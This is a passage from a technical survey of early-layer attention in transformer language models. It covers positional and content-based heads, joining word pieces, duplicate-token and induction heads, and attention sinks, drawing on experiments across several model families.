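The main objection to the view is that a head can attend to a token because of its position and still copy its content. The 2023 experiment demonstrates this with the fifth-layer head. Given a prompt to repeat "ninja turtle pirate" that ended after "ninja", GPT-2 gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. Normally, the previous-token head copies information about "ninja" to the position of "turtle", where a later induction head can find it.

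The experiment redirected the head so that "pirate" received the information about "ninja" instead, and doubled the head's output. This raised the probability of "pirate" to 65% and lowered that of "turtle" to 26%, so the model's answer depended on what this positional head copied. Redirecting the head without doubling its output had little effect, perhaps because the earlier previous-token heads were still supplying the correct information.

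Apart from the effect of repeated words, such a head fails the selection test, but it passes the transmission test. The contextual heads are similar, since the next block can use what they gather to distinguish British from American text. Both kinds of attention are therefore non-referential, but the model still uses the tokens' content.

A second objection is that content can still matter a great deal in heads that follow position more. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of GPT-2's size on strings hundreds of symbols long, generated from artificial grammars with nested rules. They found that attention weights depended mainly on distance, with some heads covering short distances and others long ones. They then subtracted from each weight the average weight for its distance to see what position didn't explain.

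The remainder was largest on symbols that end a grammatical unit, especially between such a symbol and the nearest earlier ones. A model would need to attend to those earlier symbols to work out how the units fit together. A version of the model whose attention depended only on relative position did well on the grammars, but not as well as the best versions with ordinary attention. These results show that the smaller part of a weight can hold information the model needs. They do not measure how strong the remainder is in early layers on English text, because they cover the whole model and an artificial language.

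### Beyond GPT-2

The exact split into two factors depends on GPT-2 adding position vectors to token vectors. In a rotary model, the effect of position on the score can differ for every pair of tokens, so a head has no single positional pattern unless its queries and keys are nearly the same for all tokens.

Some heads in rotary models meet this condition. Cheng and colleagues ran Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each and looked for heads that give, on average, at least 0.1 of their attention weight to one fixed distance of less than five tokens. When they replaced the prompts with random tokens, most of these heads gave the same distance more than half as much weight as before, and many gave it more, so the pattern could not have depended on the meaning of the text.

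In the first layer, heads follow position more than content for reasons that differ by model. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings share a large common component, and the heads' query and key matrices pick it out, so different words end up with similar queries and keys. Qwen adds a large learned constant that has the same effect.

Their lists include 11 of the 16 first-layer heads in Gemma 7B and 8 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B, most of which attend to the current or previous token. In Qwen2.5 7B, the listed heads that attend to the current token appear only from the fifteenth layer on. The share of positional heads in the first layer varies a lot between models. The threshold, a weight of 0.1, is lenient because it leaves up to 90% of a head's attention unexplained, though it is far more than an even share across 6,000 tokens. Cheng and colleagues excluded distances from 5 to 499 tokens because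 they thought attention in that range depended mostly on meaning.

Rotary models can use fast-turning pairs to find the previous token more directly than GPT-2 does. Six of the listed first-layer heads in Gemma 7B attend to the previous token, whereas GPT-2 has no precise previous-token head until its fifth layer. Rotary models may also have an equivalent of GPT-2's group of contextual heads, since slow-turning pairs would make broad averaging easy, but the studies discussed here do not identify such a group.

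Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of early and late layers in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. They gave Gemma 2 2B a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one of them. They then swapped parts of the list and checked whether the attention weights stayed in place or moved with the words. Heads in early layers had high positional scores, meaning that their weights tended to stay in place, while the weights in late layers more often moved with the words.

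The scores compare only two places at a time, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. If a head gives two places weights of 0.7 and 0.3 both before and after their words are swapped, its positional score is 1, but its score for following the words is still 0.72. A head with equal weights gets 1 on both. High positional scores in early layers may therefore come partly from heads that spread their attention evenly. The results also depended on which person the question was about. Most heads followed the words when that person was near the start of the list, and the balance gradually reversed for people nearer the end.

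## The view that early heads point at particular tokens

In GPT-2's first layer, content strongly affects where at least five of the twelve heads attend. The early layers of larger models have similar heads. Some join the pieces of a split word, some find earlier copies of the current token, and at least one picks out words of the same kind. Heads like these are the evidence for referential attention in early layers.

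### Joining the pieces of words

Many of the word fragments that a model receives mean little by themselves. For example, "iens" completes "sapiens" after "sap" and "Aliens" after "Al". To use what it has learned about a word, a model has to combine the word's fragments, a process researchers call detokenization. The term also covers combining the words in names and fixed phrases, such as "Michael Jackson". Many researchers think detokenization is a core function of the earliest layers.

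A head that helps to join "sapiens" must attend from "iens" to "sap". It could do so because the two fragments belong together, or only because "sap" is the token just before. Kamoda and colleagues can separate these explanations with the token-with-token term of their six-term split. They fixed the current token and calculated this term for every possible earlier token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Several of the highest-ranked tokens form a word or a name with the current one:

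| Current token | Head | Earlier token | Rank among 50,257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iens | 7 | sap | 1 |
| iens | 7 | Al | 2 |
| tarian | 4 | Liber | 1 |
| yo | 3 | Tok | 1 |
| Einstein | 7 | Albert | 1 |
| Obama | 4 | Barack | 3 |

To check that these results were not due to chance, they counted which tokens come before which in a large collection of web text, then measured how well each head's token term ranks a token's common predecessors above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Head 7 averaged 0.88, head 11 0.81 and head 6 0.79. The duplicate-token heads, 1 and 5, averaged only 0.40 and 0.29, presumably because they favour copies and near-copies of the current token, which rarely come right before it.

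This measure reflects the order of the preferences but not their size. Heads 0, 6 and 10 score above 0.6, even though content mostly has a weak effect on where they attend. The score is therefore better evidence for heads 3, 4 and 7, where content has a strong effect.

The two purely positional terms both favour nearby tokens. One rises steadily with the attended token's position, so it is highest for the most recent tokens. The other oscillates but is also high for nearby tokens. Together they produce head 7's short positional pattern. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) splits first-layer attention into a positional and a content part in much the same way.

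Head 7 also has a term that depends only on the earlier token. This term had a correlation of −0.68 with how common the token is, so rare tokens attract more attention whether or not they fit the current one. This also counts as selection by content, but it has nothing to do with joining words.

Most tokens are whole words and don't need joining, so a head that performs detokenization should attend less to their neighbours. Kamoda and colleagues did not find out how GPT-2 does this. Some heads in large language models do seem to distinguish whole words from pieces of words. Ferrando and colleagues describe subword joiner heads, which attend only to earlier pieces of the current word and so can't rely on distance alone to locate where the word begins.

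### What the first piece contributes

A preference for "sap" in the weights doesn't show that later layers receive anything from it. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this in Llama 2 7B. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". Near the end of the model, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector the model computes for the whole word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" and 0.48 for "error", so the model had reconstructed "poor" well and "error" badly.

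A bad result affects what the model predicts. When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter then copied the output of the second layer's attention at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. If this output identifies the first piece, the model should compute something closer to "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the copy closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component in any layer. Copying the first layer's attention output had no effect. For ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the second-layer copy closed only about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

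Three of the layer's 32 heads together closed 39% of the gap. Their effect came almost entirely from the value vectors at the first piece, and copying queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the heads carry information from the first piece, but not that they select that piece by its content. The whole text was a start marker and two word pieces, so a head that always attends to the previous token could produce the same result. The evidence that early heads choose the right piece by its content comes mainly from GPT-2's weights, and the evidence that later computation uses the piece comes from Llama 2.

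Attention only partly joins the pieces. In pairs of words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the feedforward block's output closed 53%. The attention output therefore seems to identify the first piece, and the feedforward block combines this information with the last piece.

Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested. Models with rotary encoding mostly completed these stages within one to five layers, while models with learned position vectors, like GPT-2's, took five to ten. They suggest, but did not test, that rotary heads find the neighbouring piece more directly, which fits the contrast between Gemma 7B and GPT-2 described earlier.

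In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter split words into five pieces, each middle piece did this within a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position. A head at the last piece can therefore get information about the first piece from a position in between. The method compares each split word with its single-token version, so none of these results cover rare names and technical terms, which are normally split and have no such version.

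### Finding earlier copies of a token

Duplicate-token heads attend from a token to its earlier copies. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small handles repeated names, tested for them with a sequence of random tokens repeated once. For each token in the second half, it measured the attention to the copy 100 tokens earlier. Head 1 in the first layer and head 0 in the fourth were among the three highest-scoring heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) recomputed the scores in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* and found that head 5 in the first layer scored highest.

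Grammar and topic can't explain attention between random tokens, but the copy is always the same distance away, whereas in ordinary text the distance varies. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) measured attention from repeated tokens to their first occurrence at 35,998 places in Wikipedia text. The two first-layer heads gave a first occurrence about 50 times as much attention as tokens without a match, and head 11 in the second layer gave it 23 times as much. Comparison heads from the same layers showed no such preference.

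Balogh also wrote 100 sentences in which a word occurs twice, such as one where a doctor examines a patient and the doctor then prescribes medicine. In a second version, a synonym such as "physician" replaced the repeated word:

| Head | Attention to the earlier copy | Attention to an unrelated word | Attention after a synonym, as a share of attention to a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, head 1 | 0.478 | 0.003 | 8% |
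| First layer, head 5 | 0.452 | 0.006 | 1% |
| Second layer, head 11 | 0.478 | 0.009 | 29% |

Balogh changed the later word, whereas the selection test changes the attended one. This makes little difference for a head that compares two tokens, since either change breaks the match, so the result is good evidence that these heads select by content. Head 5 in the first layer responds almost only to the identical token, while head 11 in the second layer also responds to words with similar meanings.

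The heads must also attend somewhere when there is no earlier copy of the current token. Kamoda and colleagues found that head 1 in the first layer mostly attends to the current token, which matches itself perfectly. In that head, the token term ranges from −47 to 127, while the main positional term stays between about −40 and 0, so the match easily outweighs position.

The status of head 0 in the fourth layer is less certain. Balogh first counted it as a fourth head of this type but later removed it. On words that had not occurred before, it still gave the earlier text more than a tenth of its attention every time. This test may be too strict, because a head that attends mostly to the first token when there is no earlier copy might also fail it. A known induction head was among the comparison heads that failed.

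There is some evidence that later layers use this disputed head's output. Take the sentence "Anna and Maria met, and Anna gave a book to", which should continue with "Maria". According to *Talking Heads* (2024), the fourth-layer head feeds an eighth-layer head in a group that keeps later heads from attending to the repeated name. In the example, this would stop them from copying "Anna".

The ablation results are less clear. Balogh replaced the outputs of all four heads with their averages, which raised perplexity by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. Setting the outputs to zero instead raised perplexity by 14.3% on the sentences with repeats and hardly changed it on the others. Balogh considers averaging more reliable. On that evidence, the model depends on these heads, but they do more than detect repeats.

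### The induction circuit on three tokens

An induction head also responds to repetition, but it attends to the token after the earlier copy. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "red kite red". Following the account of Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the two heads work like this:

1. At "kite", the previous-token head attends to the first "red". It adds information to the residual stream at "kite" that the token before was "red".
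2. At the second "red", the query of the induction head matches this added information, so the head attends to "kite".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "kite" to the current position, which makes "kite" more likely as the next token.

The previous-token head selects by position, so if the text began with "blue kite", it would still attend from "kite" to the word before. The induction head selects by content, but its query matches what the earlier head added at a position rather than the token there. With "blue kite red", it would no longer attend to "kite", because the information stored there would not match "red". With "red fox red", it would attend to "fox" and make "fox" more likely.

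Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a model can't rely on familiar phrases. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Such a head passes both the selection test and the transmission test.

However, a one-layer model can't have induction heads, since the circuit needs two layers. In GPT-2 small, Balogh's classification puts all 16 induction heads in the sixth layer or later and the 11 previous-token heads between the third and seventh layers. Its early layers therefore contain no induction heads and only some of the previous-token heads that the circuit also needs.

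The circuit differs in other models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* used the weights of Mistral-7B to trace where heads that read distant text get their information. For 167 of the 248 heads it examined, the strongest source was a head in the first two layers. These source heads gave the previous token 0.49 of their attention on average, compared with 0.018 for heads in general. By contrast, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B that always attends to the previous token and passes information from it to induction heads.

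The Mistral study also measured how much matching tokens affect attention when distance is held fixed. Averaged over all the model's heads, a token gets 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance if the token before it matches the current one. If the two tokens before it match the last two tokens of the text so far, it gets 3.8 times the usual amount.

### One early head with three behaviours

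*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a commercial model, Claude Haiku 3.5. It uses an Anthropic tool of the same name to examine what an attention head does across a large and varied collection of text. The tool shows where the head attends in many examples and which features in the model account for a given attention weight.

One early-layer head was already known to measure the width of a line of text. It attends from a line break to the previous line break, and character-counting heads in the previous layer help it do this. HeadVis showed that the same head also connects the pieces of split years and long words. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

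To check whether these are distinct behaviours, Luger and colleagues collected the token pairs that produced the head's largest outputs. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. Years, word pieces and line breaks formed separate clusters in each. The analysis did not determine these groups, because the researchers had sorted the pairs using simple rules about the tokens.

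The outputs matter because a head that produced the same output in all three situations might have mixed them together. Since the outputs form separate clusters, later layers could distinguish the three behaviours, but the clusters don't show that they do. Luger and colleagues regard the method as a way to form hypotheses. They have not done the stronger test of splitting the head into three simpler heads and checking that together these reproduce the original.

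When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that nobody has explained. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed it. The tokens for 1986 and 1987 occupy the same positions, so position can't produce the cut-off. The two years differ in the current token, "986" or "987". The cut-off therefore shows that the head's attention depends on the current token, but not that it depends on the "1" it attends to. The features are better evidence that it depends on the "1", because a feature for that token contributes to the score. The head's attention to the previous line break also suggests that it selects tokens by content, since lines vary in length.

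HeadVis also found induction heads throughout the model. The early ones often copy literally, meaning the current token must exactly match an earlier one. Those in the middle layers accept looser matches, such as one that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words share a vowel sound. Luger and colleagues also found attention patterns in the middle layers harder to interpret in terms of tokens, as with a head that compares places. If this holds for other models, early heads are the most likely to attend based on the visible token.

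In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a different arrangement in four open models. Heads that help to copy whole words were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while heads that help to copy single tokens were more scattered and more often late. However, the induction score in HeadVis comes from attention weights, whereas Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head changed the prediction.

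Whole-word heads attend to the last piece of a word, where detokenization gathers information about all its pieces. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 of the single-token heads in Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. It could still use the meaning of the words but had partly lost the ability to copy them exactly.

### A head that avoids identical words

Head 5 in GPT-2's second layer, usually written L1H5, attends to words of the same category. "Cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" attends to "green" and "blue". But "cat" doesn't attend to itself or to other copies of "cat". If the text has no other member of the category, the head attends to the start marker.

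An ablation experiment tested which inputs the head needs for this. It measured how much of the head's attention went to other members of the right category in a shuffled list of colours, animals, numbers and moods. The experiment replaced each of the head's four inputs in turn with its average. Averaging the token embeddings or the first layer's feedforward block mattered, but averaging the position vectors or the first layer's attention had almost no effect, so in this test the head's scores depended on which tokens were present and not on their order.

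It may seem odd that a head can favour similar words and avoid identical ones, since a word is most similar to itself. The explanation lies in the QK circuit. Its symmetric part, which reproduces the behaviour by itself, gives the score between two vectors x and y as a sum over directions p:

score(x, y) = λ₁(p₁·x)(p₁·y) + λ₂(p₂·x)(p₂·y) + …

The λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. When both vectors point the same way along a direction, that direction raises the score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative. In L1H5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues are negative.

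Suppose there are only two directions. The first distinguishes colours from other words and has an eigenvalue of 2. The second distinguishes individual words and has an eigenvalue of −1. Let "red" be (2, 1), "blue" (2, −1) and "dog" (0, 1). The scores from "red" are then:

| Attended word | Colour direction | Individual direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 | 7 |
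| blue | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | −1 × 1 × (−1) = 1 | 9 |
| dog | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 | −1 |

"Red" attends most to "blue", less to itself and hardly at all to "dog". Setting the negative eigenvalue to zero would give "red" and "blue" the same score of 8, and making it positive would give "red" the higher score. In the real head, scaling all the negative eigenvalues together toward zero, or reversing their sign, made tokens attend more to themselves, as expected, and preserved the grouping by category.

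L1H5 is probably the clearest case of selection by content in GPT-2's early layers. But the experiments measured only where the head attends, so they do not show whether later layers use its output. L1H5 was also an outlier among all the model's heads on the same category score, which makes it a poor guide to what early heads usually do.

### How typical these heads are

Researchers often study a head because it does something striking. Luger and colleagues chose the head with three behaviours partly because the behaviours were easy to separate, though they found it without much searching and expect to find more like it. To estimate fairly how common such heads are, researchers have to start from all the heads in a model.

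Researchers have inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by hand, looking at the ten most prominent features for each head. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a layer's activity into features. In the first four layers, these features mostly concerned single tokens, pairs of tokens, particular verbs and fragments of names, though some tracked the topic of the text.

Some of the survey's results agree with the other studies. In the first layer, nine of the ten features for head 5 concerned duplicate tokens, and heads 8 and 9 mostly tracked context, as expected of heads that average over recent text. But for head 1, which Balogh classes with the duplicate-token heads, the top six features were all variants of "of". The survey describes what heads write to the residual stream, so it is only indirect evidence of what determines where they attend.

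More than 90% of the heads seemed to have several roles. Only 14 plausibly had a single role, and even these could have others, since the survey covered ten features per head. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, achieved wider coverage by working from the weights of six models. Their automatic method produced descriptions that human judges found plausible for most heads. A plausible description is much weaker evidence than the experiments on L1H5 or the duplicate-token heads, but those experiments cover only a handful of early heads.

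Balogh counted duplicate-token heads of the kind described above in four models:

| Model | All heads | Such heads | In early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 27 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 4 | 3 |

They are a small minority of heads in each model, though nearly all of them are early.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* classified Mistral-7B's attention on ordinary text, using passages from four novels. Outside sinks, 1.5% of the attention went to earlier copies of the current token and 1.7% to the tokens that followed the latest copy. About half went to the current token and the 64 tokens before it, and this share was similar at every depth.

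These figures suggest that matching repeated tokens accounts for little of the attention on prose. They are weaker evidence about detokenization, because the study sorted most nearby attention by distance alone. It would count attention from "iens" to "sap", or from "776" to "1", as attention to the previous token, even if the head attended to that token because of its content. A good deal of the local half of the attention could therefore depend on content, but these measurements don't show how much.

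## Attention that rests on a token without reading it

Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of a text and take almost nothing from it. Such attention sinks are the strongest case of non-referential attention, because they usually fail both the selection test and the transmission test. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *From Attention to Activation* that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 medium. It is the most attended token in 76% of head-position pairs, and in up to 98% in Llama models.

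These figures are averages over whole models. Sinks are much rarer in the first few layers, so the figures may be weak evidence about early attention.

### How a head attends and does almost nothing

Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its weight to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.05 to other tokens, whose value vectors have length 1. The weighted sum of the values has length at most 0.095 + 0.05 = 0.145. If the head gave all its weight to one of the other tokens, the length would be 1.

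In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that from about the second layer of Llama 3 8B on, the first token's vector in the residual stream is far longer than any other token's, but its keys and values are much shorter than average. The short keys are odd because a short key should produce a low attention score, yet the first token receives heavy attention.

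A short key can get a higher attention score than a long one if its direction is closer to the query's. Suppose a query has length 10. Leaving aside the division by √d, an ordinary key of length 10 at an angle whose cosine is 0.05 gives a score of 10 × 10 × 0.05 = 5, while a key of length 2 with a cosine of 0.8 gives 10 × 2 × 0.8 = 16. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key is short but still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

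Gu and colleagues count sinks by averaging the weight that a head gives to the first token over all positions in a text. They call the head a sink head if the average exceeds 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 64-token text would score 0.07. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B are sink heads on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, so sinks depend little on whether the text makes sense.

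### How the first position becomes a sink

A model that attends to the first position regardless of the word there must be able to recognise that position. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B recognises it within two layers, even without a start marker.

The process begins with the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head's output there comes from a single value vector. At every later position the output is an average of several value vectors, which partly cancel each other because they point in different directions. Peng and colleagues model this by giving every value vector length 1 and a cosine of α with one shared direction. If the weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected squared length of the average is:

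α² + (1 − α²)(p₁² + p₂² + …)

At the first position the only weight is 1, so the length is 1. With α = 0.6 and attention spread evenly over four tokens, the squared length is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52, and the length is about 0.72. Over 64 tokens, the length falls to about 0.61. The model is idealised, but the measured attention output in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B follows the same trend. Its length is 0.87 at the first position, 0.73 four tokens later and 0.59 after another 60 tokens.

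The feedforward blocks of the first two layers detect this difference and add a very long vector at the first position. Across 1,024 texts that began with different words, this vector pointed in nearly the same direction. It is also so long that little of the word's own vector remains after the rescaling before the next block. If the word's vector has length 1 and the added vector has length 100, the word contributes about a hundredth of the total. Later heads therefore receive almost the same key from the first position in every text, and training can align their queries with it.

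Texts that repeat a single token are a good test of this account. An average of identical value vectors is the same as any one of them, so in a model with rotary encoding, every position should have the same vector in the residual stream, as Gu and colleagues proved. In practice, they all get the very long vector, and the attention disperses. The share of sink heads fell from 92% to zero in Llama 2 7B, but only from 77% to 62% in GPT-2 XL, presumably because GPT-2 XL's learned position vectors still mark the first position.

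Changing the mask also moves the sink. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to any earlier token was enough to turn it into a sink. When Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model without the mask among the first ten tokens, the fifth token became the sink.

But the mask alone doesn't determine the sink's position. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, on texts in which they had replaced the first two tokens with random ones. The sink moved to the second token: 14% of heads had a sink there, compared with 2% at the first. The first token was still the only one that attended solely to itself. The mask seems to make the first position easy to distinguish, while the training data influence whether the model uses it as a sink.

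### Sinks and training

Peng and colleagues also trained models with a little over a billion parameters from scratch. After 20 billion tokens of text, 36% of heads were sink heads in a model trained with a start marker and 10% in one trained without. After 100 billion tokens, the shares were 77% and 80%. The marker therefore makes sinks form faster, but models form them without it.

They then tried to help sinks form earlier. One method stops training the model to predict the token after the start marker, so that the marker's position has no other job. Another reserves 16 of the numbers in the residual stream for the first position and sets all its other numbers to zero, which makes that position unmistakable. They compared these methods with gated attention, which lets the model scale down the output of its attention heads directly and so removes most of the need for a sink. The table gives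 results after 20 billion tokens at one of the three learning rates they tried:

| Model | Sink heads | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 54% | 52.3% |
| No prediction at the marker | 51% | 53.9% |
| Reserved numbers | 71% | 54.6% |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.6% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that forming sinks earlier is beneficial, but the evidence for this is mixed. Gated attention, which produced almost no sinks, did as well as the best sink-promoting method. Among the ordinary transformers at the three learning rates, the one with the smallest share of sink heads (33%) had the highest accuracy. After 100 billion tokens, the final versions of all these models were within about half a percentage point of the ordinary one. The experiments show that a model can benefit from an easy way to switch heads off, but not that the mechanism has to be a sink.

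### Where in the model sinks begin

The two-layer process implies that sinks on an ordinary first word should appear only in the third layer. Peng and colleagues report the share of sink heads averaged from a given layer to the last one, and the differences between these averages give the approximate share in each layer:

| Model | Start marker | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
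| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When the input has a marker, a large share of first-layer heads already have a sink. These sinks disappear when the marker is removed, so the heads must be responding to its embedding. By the selection test, their attention depends on the marker's identity, even though the marker has no meaning to read. From the third layer on, a sink forms on whatever token comes first, so position is enough. The same model can therefore have identity-based sinks and, a few layers later, position-based ones.

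In Mistral 7B, by contrast, removing the marker reduced the share of heads with a sink on the first position from 87% to 2% and slightly improved the model's predictions. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of recent ones, so later tokens cannot attend directly to the first. However, Gu and colleagues trained small models with such windows and still found sinks on the first token, provided the window was large enough. Mistral may also have kept a sink that the measure missed, because the measure counts only the first position, and Oh, Shin and Oh found that Mistral's sink moves to the first period when the marker is missing.

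Other models form sinks in later layers. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the same subtraction gives about 1% of heads in the second to fourth layers, 24% in the next four and 85% from the ninth layer on. In the ordinary transformer that Peng and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, none of the heads in the first two layers were sink heads, compared with about 50% in the next two layers and 98% in the remaining layers.

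GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, has an even longer stretch without strong sinks. An analysis of about 40 short prompts averaged the last token's attention over the heads in each layer. In roughly the first eight layers, this attention was spread fairly evenly over the prompt. It then switched quite abruptly to the first token, and spread out again only at the very end of the model. The analysis suggests, as speculation, that the early layers may need access to all the tokens at once to work out syntax and join word pieces.

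The average over heads can be even when no single head attends evenly. If ten heads each put all their weight on a different one of ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for every token. In GPT-2 small, the first token's share of attention is also low in roughly the first three layers and exceeds half after about the fifth. But its individual early heads spread their attention less evenly than one might infer from the averages for GPT-2 XL.

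Short prompts could also exaggerate the first token's share of attention, since a head that normally attends far back has no earlier token to attend to. The same analysis therefore measured 80 passages of 800 tokens each from two books. The first token's share fell over the first 50 tokens but stayed at about a quarter or more on average, even after 512 tokens.

How much sinks matter to early attention depends on the model. In the first quarter of the network, sinks dominate at least six of eight layers in Llama 3.1 8B but only about four of twelve in GPT-2 XL. In the first layer, strong sinks appear mainly in models that have a start marker. Without a start marker, a first-layer head has to put its weight on ordinary tokens, so the evidence on positional and content-based heads is most informative there.

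### A place for unused attention

Gu and colleagues argue that the sink works as a learned bias that absorbs the attention a head doesn't use. If so, a model with a dedicated place for unused attention shouldn't need to put it on the first token.

In one experiment, researchers gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token, and fixed its value vector at zero. Without the extra key, 18% of heads in their small models had a sink on the first token. With it, 73% had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, was 3.72 with the extra key and 3.73 without it. Adding a learned value vector without a key made almost no difference to the sinks.

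They then lengthened the fixed value vector, so that attending to the extra key was no longer free:

| Length of the extra value vector | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0% |
| 5 | 44% | 4% |
| 20 | 2% | 26% |

A head that attends to a long value vector adds something to the residual stream whether it is useful or not. As these unhelpful additions grew, the models went back to using the first token, and the loss hardly changed. This is good evidence that heads attend to the first token because its value vector is small.

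If the argument is right, sinks should also disappear when heads can leave weight unassigned. Sigmoid attention turns each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights don't have to sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, it reduced the share of sink heads from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In the small models, making the sigmoid weights sum to one brought the sinks back.

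Kaul and colleagues got a similar result by adding 1 to the softmax denominator. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, the first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, and perplexity went from 22.9 to 22.7. The fall from 65% to 3.3% quoted earlier comes from their largest model, which they also trained with a different optimiser. In their results table, those two figures are the share of cases where the first token receives the most attention, not its share of all attention.

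### Protection against over-mixing

Another explanation is that sinks limit what researchers call over-mixing. Each head blends information from different positions. If every layer blends heavily, the vectors at different positions become more and more alike, and the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. A sink reduces this blending by taking weight away from the other tokens.

Suppose a head attends evenly to ten tokens, so a change in one token's value vector reaches the output with a weight of 0.1. If one of the ten is a sink that takes 0.9 of the weight, the other nine split the remaining 0.1 evenly, and a change in one of them reaches the output with a weight of about 0.011. Over many layers, reductions like this would stop a small change from spreading through the whole text.

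An experiment on Gemma 7B tested for this effect by altering the input vector of the second token and measuring how much the vectors at other positions changed. They changed less when the text began with a start marker, which served as a sink, than when it did not, as the explanation predicts. But Gemma normally receives a marker, so the model may be more sensitive without one because the input is unfamiliar. The finding that small attention windows prevent sinks also fits the explanation, since a head with a small window has fewer tokens to mix. However, a small window also excludes the first token for most of the text.

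The two explanations are compatible. The learned bias describes how a head uses a sink, and over-mixing is one reason why it might help a model if its heads contribute little. Only the over-mixing explanation depends on depth. The LessWrong post *the curious case of the bos token* points out that sinks also form in models with one to three layers trained on a simple copying task. Guo and colleagues' one-layer model, described earlier, is an example. It has no later layers in which mixing could build up, so over-mixing can't be the only cause of sinks, and they can form just because a head has to stay inactive at some positions.

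Over-mixing may still explain why sinks are so widespread in large models. It also fits their absence from the first layers, where tokens haven't mixed yet and joining word pieces requires some mixing. But the experiments above weren't designed to test that prediction, and the two-layer process explains the absence more directly, since the long vector doesn't exist yet.

### Sinks on other tokens

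The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in mid-text differ from the first-token sink mainly in that they form in the middle layers and last for between 2 and 22 layers. They also attract less attention. They are stronger and last for more layers when the feedforward block gives them a longer vector.

Secondary sinks also start in the middle layers, where the first token's own sink is weakest. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks may compensate for this weakness. They looked for them in 11 model families and found them in the Qwen families and in DeepSeek-14B, but not in CodeLlama or several others, so presumably not all transformers need them. Secondary sinks are weak or absent in small base models and become more prominent after additional training on mathematics, which may mean that they are useful for long chains of reasoning.

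These sinks are not part of early attention, but they may originate partly in earlier layers. In DeepSeek-14B, the vectors of tokens that will become sinks already form a separate cluster from those of other uninformative tokens by layer 19, several layers before the difference appears in the attention pattern.

### What attention to a sink can still convey

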